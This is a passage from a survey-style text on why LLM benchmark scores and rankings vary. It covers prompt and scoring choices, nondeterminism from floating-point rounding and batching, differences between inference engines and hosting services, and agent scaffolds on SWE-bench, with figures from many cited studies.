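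Likelihood scoring accounts for part of Gemma-4-31B's 58-point range, but at most 22 points. The model came ninth and tenth in the two configurations that use it, and one of them probably produced its lowest score, 30.6%. But it also placed below second in one of the digit configurations, where the runner-up scored 52.5%, so it scored no more than that there. Its range would therefore still be at least 36 points without the two likelihood configurations.

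It has a much larger effect on the number of fragile items, because a single poor configuration can make most of a benchmark fragile. Gemma-4-31B got 88.0% of items right under the reference configuration and 30.6% under its worst, so at least 65% of its correct answers would count as fragile even if it had been perfectly consistent under the other 25 configurations. When the scoring method changed and the rest of the reference configuration stayed the same, an average of 31% of items were correct throughout, compared with 40% for changes of template and 60% for changes in the order of options. But the likelihood prompts also hide the options, so the scoring comparison changes the question too, and a question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense without its options.

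The ties on robust items are also weaker evidence than they seem. Two models can differ on an item that is robust for both only if one gets it right all 26 times and the other gets it wrong all 26 times, with the options in six different orders and sometimes not shown at all. Very few items could meet this condition even if one model were clearly better. Between 72 and 336 items were robust for both models in a pair, and these will mostly be very easy or very hard. Gemma-4-31B leads by at least 158 items in all 12 configurations with plain or parenthesised letters. The ties are little reason to doubt that lead, though they do show that it depends on the kind of prompt.

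A further problem is that Parupudi put the correct answer first in the TruthfulQA items, so the right answer was always A in the reference configuration. Most of the models scored lower with this order than with a shuffled one. The main results hold without TruthfulQA, although the number of winners falls from four to three. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. Changing the prompting strategy altered the ranking of open reasoning models, but by less once TruthfulQA's options had been shuffled.

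Parupudi's results are also relevant to shortened benchmarks, which keep only the items that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 items that did this best were fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all items. A benchmark made of just these 100 items had an average of 5.7 different winners across the grid, up from four for the full benchmark. Most of that increase came from having fewer items, since 100 items chosen at random had an average of 5.1 winners.

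### Three models in every possible order

Besides comparing three evaluation packages in *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues tested different configurations within their own harness. They ran three open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks related to alignment: TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes). They varied the prompt template, decoding settings, number of worked examples and scoring method. Excluding impossible combinations, there were 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, which gave 612 scores across the three models.

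They used a rank-reversal rate to measure how often two models change places. For each pair, they counted the configurations in which each model scored higher, then divided the smaller count by the total number of configurations. If model A leads in 31 of 48 configurations, model B leads in 14 and they tie in three, the rate is 14/48, or 29%. The rate is zero if one of the models never leads, and it can't exceed 50%. A lead of one item counts as much as a lead of 100 items.

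The table gives the rate for whichever pair of models reversed most often:

| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Option probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | not available | 25.0% |

On TruthfulQA, the three models kept the same order in all 12 configurations that compared option probabilities (likelihood scoring). Much of the instability on that benchmark comes from written answers, and mixing the two scoring methods adds more. Counting only written answers lowers instability rates on TruthfulQA and BBQ but not on ToxiGen or XSTest, which suggests that likelihood scoring is not the main cause on every benchmark.

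On XSTest, which tests for refusals of harmless requests, the three models finished in all six possible orders, depending on the configuration. An evaluator could have picked a configuration to support any ranking of them. Unreadable replies do not seem to explain this, because all six orders still occurred when Li and colleagues kept only configurations in which the harness could read at least 95% of each model's replies. When a fairly random decoding setting, a temperature of 0.7, was excluded, five orders remained.

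Three equally good models would probably also produce all six orders if small random differences decided each of 48 comparisons. So the result shows that these models' order on XSTest is unreliable, but not that changing the configuration can reverse a large difference between models. The models were also small and compressed to 4-bit precision, and each benchmark used one fixed sample of about 295 items. Li and colleagues chose the configurations by hand from common practice and do not claim that these choices represent how evaluators work in general.

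### Is it the model or the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of what researchers call prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional scoring method compared the likelihoods a model assigned to the options, which was possible only for the four open models. For two other benchmarks, it applied fixed rules to the written answer. In the alternative method, each model wrote a reply, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the question and the correct answer, judged whether the reply matched that answer.

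The difference was sometimes dramatic. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2-9B scored anywhere from 25% to 90% under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. With the judge, the standard deviation of its scores fell from 28 points to 0.5. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation. 1.7 points would fit.)

Rankings also became more stable. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and calculated the average Spearman correlation between the rankings. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers its correlation with the original ranking from 1 to 0.8.

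| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, the fixed rules could match equivalent mathematical expressions, and they did as well as the judge. So any scoring method that correctly identifies right answers can fix the problem, even if it doesn't use a language model.

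On GPQA-Diamond, however, the order of the four open models remained unstable even with the judge. The rank correlation rises to 0.90 when the three closed models are included. The closed models are probably much stronger on this test, and the order of two models is harder to reverse when they clearly differ in ability. A high rank correlation may therefore depend as much on which models are compared as on how stable the test is.

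The same study also found differences between templates that rigid scoring can't explain, because people marked the answers. Three people marked Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same mark under every template. On GPQA-Diamond only 52% did, so the model was right with some templates and wrong with others on nearly half the questions. The total score can still stay much the same if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

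Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, found something similar when they reworded the questions themselves. The median model got 37% of MMLU questions and 55% of TruthfulQA questions right under some wordings and wrong under others. Ordinary randomness explains only part of this variation. When Qwen3-8B answered a TruthfulQA question twice, one answer was right and the other wrong 6.6% of the time if the wording was the same, and 17.2% of the time if it was different.

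The effect of scoring also depends on the task. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested six open models with five prompt wordings and measured how far the gap between two models moved. If model A leads by 4 points with one wording and trails by 6 with another, the gap has moved by 10 points. On questions about graphs (networks of connected points), the median movement was 25 points when the harness read the probabilities of the answer letters at the start of the reply. It fell to 5 points when they added a line saying "ANSWER:" and read the probabilities there. On questions about molecules and musical notation, the same change made almost no difference.

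They also found that the prompt's wording affected whether some models called a tool, which is a separate problem from reading their answers. On the molecule questions, scores moved by a median of 2 points when the prompt already contained the output of a chemistry tool, but by 17 points when models had to decide whether to call the tool. Qwen3-8B, for example, called a tool to count the atoms in one molecule under four of the wordings and got the right answer each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count them itself, ran out of space and got the question wrong.

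Rankings can also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions for several kinds of judge and had people check that the new versions described the same task. They measured agreement between verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating identical instructions gave 0.89, but rewording them gave an average of 0.40, and some rewordings reversed the order of the models under test. Agreement was especially low for judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on the quality of a dialogue (0.26) and for judges that rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10 (0.28).

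The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* had an easier task, since it only had to check whether a reply matched a known answer. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave almost identical scores for most models. Using a judge thus seems to work well when the problem is that a scoring method misses correct answers, but less reliably when a test requires judging quality.

Rigid scoring can explain many of the most extreme changes in score, such as Gemma-2-9B's 65-point swing on ARC-Challenge, but it cannot explain the many changes people found in GPQA answers, or why a model calls a tool under one wording and not another.

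### Small effects that still move models by seven places

MÖVE, a German benchmark for the public sector, shows how prompts can have a small effect on scores and a large one on ranks. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, had 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters summarise 850 EU legal documents under three prompts. One was generic, one described the role and the context, and one asked for a summary with four named sections. (The paper prints the generic prompt as an instruction to translate the text. This is presumably a slip, since the models scored almost as well with it.)

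The overall score averaged three measures of quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Some of that variation could not have affected the ranking, because more specific prompts tended to raise scores for all models. The average score rose by 0.021 from the generic prompt to the most specific one.

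Individual models nevertheless moved by up to seven places. The 15 models' scores spanned 0.242, so neighbouring models were only 0.017 apart on average, half the typical prompt effect, and those in the middle were closer still. The average Kendall correlation between rankings (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.68, so about 16% of pairs swapped order when the prompt changed. The strongest and weakest groups stayed apart under all three prompts, and Dalerci and colleagues recommend reading the results as broad tiers.

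The 14% depends on the choice of models. With only the five best, the spread between models would have been smaller, and the same prompt effect would have been a larger share of it. The study also tested only summarising, although prompts might be expected to matter more there than on a multiple-choice test, because the model has more freedom in how to respond.

### Which comparisons are safe?

Neighbours in a ranking are much less likely to change places when the gap between their scores is large. In Parupudi's grid, the only neighbouring pair that never changed places was 8.2 points apart under the reference configuration. Four pairs with gaps of about 5 or 6 points each changed places in 1 to 12 of the 26 configurations, and pairs less than 2 points apart each did so in 10 to 21.

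A large gap between two models can still reverse if the scoring method doesn't suit one of them. Gemma-4-31B beat Mixtral-8x7B by 25 points under the reference configuration but lost to it under both likelihood configurations. Before trusting any gap, an evaluator should check that the harness can read both models' answers. The evaluator can then try several reasonable prompts and see how much the *difference* between the models changes. If it moves by 3 points, a 10-point lead is probably safe, but a 2-point lead isn't.

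Two models with close average scores may not have a single correct order. Faghih and colleagues looked at 118 pairs whose average scores across wordings were within 2 points. In about half of them, one model was more likely to succeed at least once in five wordings, and the other was more likely to succeed in all five. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same average, but Llama-3-8B was 10 points ahead on succeeding every time and 9.3 points behind on succeeding at least once. On this benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B is the better choice for someone who can check an answer and try again, and Llama-3-8B is better for someone who needs dependable answers.

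Stronger recent models appear less sensitive to prompts, at least on tests with clear answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three very different prompts. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. QwQ-32B stayed at about 93%, and two small models stayed below 64%, so the broad order was stable. But Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4 under two prompts and lost to it by 0.2 points, about two questions, under the one with detailed instructions. The top models' scores were also so close to 100% that a prompt had little room to improve them.

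Results for newer models are similar. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), switching among four prompts changed GPT-6 Luna's score about as much as rerunning the same prompt. The much smaller Qwen3.5-2B's score varied by up to 31 points across prompts on one test set. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, rewording the problems barely changed any model's accuracy. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did get some reworded problems wrong that they had answered correctly before, but the strongest recent models were more consistent. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), eight models, including Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same average answers to a questionnaire and a paraphrased version of it.

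Results are more mixed for open-ended tasks. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compares 17 recent models at building web applications. When Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Three of the six pairs that reversed were less than 0.04 points apart, compared with 2.7 points between the best and worst models. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary analysis, the judge Sol's ranking of 17 models had a correlation of 0.99 with people's ranking, but a Qwen judge's had only 0.82. *Omni2Web* (2026), another test of building websites, combines several measures into one score. Changing their weights left the same model first on one of its tasks but moved Qwen3.8-27B from thirteenth to fifth. In *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent alien creatures, the ranking held only partly across five wordings of one prompt.

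For current frontier models, there is fairly good evidence that sensible changes of prompt make little difference on questions with clear answers, and some evidence that the top models on open-ended tasks stay on top when the judge changes. Most of these tests use only a few prompts, though, and Parupudi does not claim that the effects in the 26-configuration grid would be as large for closed frontier models. It is also unclear how far results from easy tests carry over to hard ones. Gemma-2-9B's answers changed much more often on the harder GPQA-Diamond than on ARC-Challenge, perhaps because it was often guessing. A frontier model might behave the same way on questions hard enough to make it guess, and developers now need such questions to tell the best models apart.

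## Why does the same test give a different score when it is run again?

Even when an evaluator fixes the questions, the prompt and the scoring method, a second run of the test can give a different score. Evaluators often have the model choose its tokens partly at random, so its answers vary between runs. The token probabilities can also differ slightly depending on the hardware and the inference engine, the software that runs the trained model. Many evaluators also pay another company to run the model, and that company may cut replies short or ignore a setting.

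An evaluator can average out the effects that vary from run to run, but repeating the test doesn't remove those that push the score in the same direction every time.

### How much comes from random sampling?

At any temperature above zero, the engine picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. The picks depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so evaluators usually change the seed when they repeat a run.

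Chance affects scores most on small tests. AIME, a US mathematics competition, is a popular test for reasoning models. The 2024 set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The 15 is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs rather than a standard deviation, because if a model's successes on 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.5 × 0.5/30), or 9.1 points. Most standard deviations on AIME 2024 in the paper's later results are between 3 and 7 points.

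Averaging a score over K runs divides its standard deviation by √K. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

Running the test more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of problems. A single run has a standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points, from the choice of problems and the random sampling of answers together. Sampling alone would give an error of 4.8 points. Because the two errors combine as squares, even an unlimited number of runs would only bring the total down to 6.7 points.

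Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models whose developers had published gains. The models below all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and their developers trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Each score is an average of ten runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
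|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 (4.8) | 22.3 (5.2) |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (6.0) | 21.3 (4.2) |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (7.7) | 22.7 (5.6) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 (4.6) | 24.7 (6.5) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (5.5) | 24.0 (6.4) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (4.3) | 27.0 (3.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (6.6) | 30.3 (4.3) |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but in the retest these models gained 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks.

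They point out that the gains fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs, but this comparison is too strict because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. The standard error of the difference between STILL-3 and the starting model is about 2.3 points, so sampling luck probably doesn't explain all of STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024. STILL-3 leads by only 1.7 points on AIME 2025, so the gain may be mostly specific to the 2024 problems.

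Other published gains held up better. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions from a stronger model produced OpenThinker, and raised the score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also helped models not yet trained to follow instructions. One such method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, although Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%.

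### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Temperature zero means greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Yet Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when it answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 responses. After that, 992 responses said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City".

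The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. BF16 can represent 1 and 1.0078125 but nothing in between. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which it rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, it rounds the result down to 1, and when it adds 0.0027 it rounds down to 1 again. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers.

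The order of addition can depend on how many requests the engine is handling. A language model's probabilities come from sums of thousands of products, which the engine computes on the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). To save time, it processes several requests together in a batch. Each core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the engine may split each sum among several cores and then add their partial results. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the evaluator can't see or control.

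The effect on the probabilities is usually too small to matter, because the most probable token is well ahead. But sometimes two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave both almost exactly 46.65%, with "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points. The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a single changed word can change the rest of the text. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which creates many chances for a near-tie and leaves a lot of text that can change after one.

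Yuan and colleagues partly attribute the changes in order to the scheduling of parallel computations, since different cores may finish first on different runs. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this. It repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time, and it argues that the operations a model needs to produce text don't usually depend on which core finishes first. On this account, an engine will give the same output if it receives exactly the same batch, and outputs differ between runs because the batch changes.

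### How far does rounding move a score?

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., NeurIPS 2025) tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups. The set-ups were every combination of GPU type (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests).

In BF16, the AIME 2024 scores of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the set-ups. The abstract describes this as up to 9% variation, but the gap between the best and worst scores was larger. On the A100s alone, scores ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%, a difference of five problems. In FP32, the model scored 43.3% on all six A100 set-ups. On MATH500, which has more problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only about 1 point.

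Rounding at temperature zero therefore seems to change scores about as much as changing the random seed does. For the same model on the same problems, Hochlehnert and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6.3 points between seeds.

A greedy score of 43.3% on every run isn't necessarily a good measure of the model. A greedy run follows one path through each problem, and that path may not be typical even if the model takes it every time. When Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 runs, the model scored between 53.4% and 55.6% in every precision and set-up they tried. Higher precision also made no visible difference with 64 runs. The standard deviation across set-ups was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, and random sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.8.

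A change in the text often has little effect on the score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't reason at length, also wrote different responses to all 30 AIME problems depending on the set-up, but its score had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, partly because it solved only about one problem in nine and so had few correct answers to lose. The effect was also small for a model that solves most of the problems. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K at temperature zero and changed only how busy the server was. The text changed on 790 of the 1,319 problems and the final answer on 33, but the score stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% because most of the changes cancelled out.

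Different hardware can change the rounding too. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over seeds. Some of this is probably luck. If they used their usual ten runs per cluster, five averages would typically spread over 4 or 5 points with no hardware effect at all. The FP32 results also suggest that neither type of GPU makes a model better or worse at mathematics, since the differences nearly vanish once the rounding errors are small enough. (Later chapters return to hardware in agent tests and interpretability.)

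### What does identical output cost?

An evaluator can reduce rounding errors by running the model in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues note that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs differed between set-ups.

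Another approach, batch-invariant computation, keeps the same precision but makes the engine add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs (kernels) to do this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. But in a speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version.

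*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that deterministic inference slows the SGLang engine by 34% on average, and recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. It also works above temperature zero, because the user can set a seed for each request. On a shared server, one user's need for deterministic output can slow everyone down. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026) with 11 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by 56% when just one of them required deterministic output.

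The slowdown has since become much smaller. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed and uses the standard kernels unchanged, which added 5.4–6.9% to the running time on two Qwen3 models. The batch-invariant mode of vLLM, another popular engine, more than doubled the running time. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but engines switch between them depending on the batch. Detent, by Xin and colleagues, fixes the choice of kernel in advance. It took 4–17% longer per token than the standard engines, while the engines' own deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

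Detent's outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model, hardware and settings. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results of batch-invariant kernels also depend on the type of GPU. These methods help with finding bugs because they make a result repeatable, but a team with different GPUs may still get different text. An evaluator who only wants an accurate average would probably gain more by using the extra computing time for more sampled runs.

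### When the inference engine changes

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested whether the choice of engine matters when everything else stays the same. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using five engines and Hugging Face's transformers library as a reference. They used a single H100 GPU, set the temperature to zero, and put only one request in each batch so that other users' requests could not affect the rounding.

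DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the transformers library and 61.9% with Ollama, an engine that people often use to run models on their own computers. Three other engines, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM, came within 0.3 points of transformers. Pape and colleagues ran each test 12 times, and on this one each engine's score was the same in all 12 runs. An evaluator who used only Ollama would therefore have seen a standard deviation of zero and no sign that the score was 16.6 points lower than with transformers.

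Most of the gap came from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama added a start-of-text marker to prompts that already had one, and removing the extra marker raised this model's score by 7.4 points. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points, presumably because a worked solution has to repeat numbers. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they must overlap. LMDeploy added the same extra marker, which lowered the model's score by 4.7 points. Qwen3-4B doesn't use a start marker, and its GSM8K scores differed by only 0.4 points across all the engines.

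The remaining differences came from how each engine speeds up its calculations. Many engines save their work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it later, which changes how they group the additions. Turning this off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points with Ollama and lowered it by 0.5 with llama.cpp. No such optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. LMDeploy was an exception to Thinking Machines Lab's account, because when two tokens were exactly tied, its choice depended on which parallel computation finished first.

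These effects rarely changed which model did better. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as they did with transformers. In the other combination, the two models that swapped places were one question apart. But the five models mostly differed a lot in ability, so this is weak evidence about models of similar ability. The gaps between engines persisted at a temperature of 0.7 and on a different GPU. The engine also affected safety results, changing the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts by 8.9 points.

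Readers often can't tell which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 9,018 whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that linked to no code, only 36% named the engine.

### When another company runs the model

Many evaluators send their questions to a company that hosts the model, so they don't control the engine or the hardware. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different companies and averaged four runs for each. Scores varied most for GLM-4.6, which Epoch AI tested through 15 companies. The model scored around 80% through Together and Fireworks and below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

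These scores partly measure how reliable the services were. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked the question wrong, which it doesn't normally do for its published benchmark results. It lists Mancer and AtlasCloud among the companies that returned empty or cut-off replies even when the model had not reached its token limit. Some companies refused requests because they had received too many, and three cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised. A few replies timed out after ten minutes.

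How requests reach the company running the model also matters. Fireworks did well when Epoch AI sent it requests directly, but when Epoch AI went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies, some requests were refused and some replies were incomplete. OpenRouter's setting for how much gpt-oss should reason also did not reach Amazon Bedrock correctly, so the model performed the same at all three levels, and someone comparing them might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

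Epoch AI found that companies served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models such as Qwen3. This is a problem for evaluators, who want to test new models as soon as they come out. They often have to try several companies until they can match a score they already trust.

Companies may also change the model itself to make it cheaper or faster to run, for example by quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits. *Token Arena* (2026) lists AIME 2025 scores from 41.5% to 51.0% for gpt-oss-120B across 19 services and attributes the gap to 8-bit versions. (The caption gives the gap as 12.5 points, but the listed scores differ by 9.5, or about three problems.) In August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares each company's version of an open model with the official weights, which Artificial Analysis runs itself. This can reveal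 problems that repeated runs through the same company would miss.

### Which errors average out?

If a score has a standard deviation of σ between runs and a constant error of b, the typical error of an average over K runs is

√(b² + σ²/K)

Suppose σ is 6.3 points, as for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, and a hidden start marker lowers the score by 4.7 points, as it did with LMDeploy on GSM8K. The typical error is then 7.9 points for one run and 4.8 for an average of 64. Nearly all of the remaining error is the constant error from the marker, so more runs would hardly reduce it. Extra start markers, repetition penalties, low token limits, lost settings and quantised weights all cause constant errors.

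Rounding usually produces the same error every time at temperature zero with the same engine, hardware and batches. But it doesn't consistently raise or lower scores, so its effect shrinks when an evaluator averages over several set-ups or over samples at a higher temperature.

The number of failed requests can vary from hour to hour, and a refused or empty reply almost always counts as a wrong answer. These failures can only lower the score, so averaging more runs makes the estimate more precise but leaves it too low. Counting unreadable replies, as Hasan and Lwowski recommend, would often reveal this problem.

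## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold?

Researchers who change an agent's scaffold but keep the same model report results ranging from no detectable difference in score to gaps of almost 50 points. Most use coding tasks, often from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the code and a description of the problem, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it has not seen. In the titles of these papers, "harness" usually means the scaffold.

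### What a scaffold decides

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that a scaffold runs. The scaffold builds every prompt from the task, the list of tools and the history so far. It then works out whether the model's reply is a final answer, a tool request or garbled text. If the reply is a tool request, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the history. It also shortens the history when it gets too long, and decides when to stop. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compares the source code of 13 coding agents and finds that they combine the same basic loops in different ways, so they don't fit neatly into types.

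The choice of tools can make a task easier or impossible. SWE-Agent, an early coding scaffold, shows the model 100 lines of a file at a time and checks its edits for errors. Brand and Denain say that these tools work better than ordinary shell commands (*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). But when they gave the tools to a range of models, some often failed to call them correctly, and those runs counted as failures. Those runs might have succeeded with simpler tools, even though the models would have known no more about programming.

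Context handling matters because the history grows with every command, and a model can only read a limited number of tokens. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to a context window of 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one scaffold. The first kept the whole conversation, while the second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Current models usually have context windows several times as large, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

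Scaffolds also differ in how they recover from errors. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 447 tasks with several scaffolds, and some of its replies were cut off at the length limit. This happened in 52 attempts with Anthropic's Claude Code, but Claude Code asked the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended with a cut-off reply. The open-source scaffold OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. Cut-off replies ended 34 of its attempts, and 33 of those failed.

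Finally, the scaffold determines when the agent has finished. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) sorted the failures of three scaffolds, OpenHands-SDK, Goose and OpenCode, on 50 tasks. OpenHands-SDK accepted a wrong solution as finished on six tasks with one model and eight with another. Goose and OpenCode never did this, though with one of the models OpenCode ran out of time on ten tasks and OpenHands-SDK on six.

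A more elaborate scaffold can also make an agent wasteful. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a task with a limited number of queries to a function. In several runs with Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 wasted most of its queries by making them in a script that didn't print the results.

### Reports of large gaps

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. A typical switch would change the score by less. Epoch AI adds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

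Some older gaps between scaffolds were larger. Brand and Denain list GPT-4o at 23% with SWE-Agent and 33.2% with a scaffold called Agentless. DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 33% with Brand and Denain's own tools, while its developers reported 57.6% with Agentless.

The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Princeton University hosts. Its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* lists results on 50 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues compare the scores with two scaffolds, SWE-Agent and HAL's own general-purpose agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with HAL's agent, GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini scored 48 points lower with HAL's agent.

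Most of these scores come from a single run, and the two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same scaffold differed by 14 points. The 34-point gap is still more than three standard errors on 50 tasks, so chance can't explain it. The more important doubt is whether both scaffolds were reasonable choices. On the same page, o3 has one score of 46% and another of 0%, and the run that solved nothing cost $586. A model that can solve 23 of 50 tasks should solve at least some of them with any scaffold that works properly for it. A gap like this probably reflects whether the model can use the lower-scoring scaffold more than how much a good scaffold adds.

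### One model, seven scores

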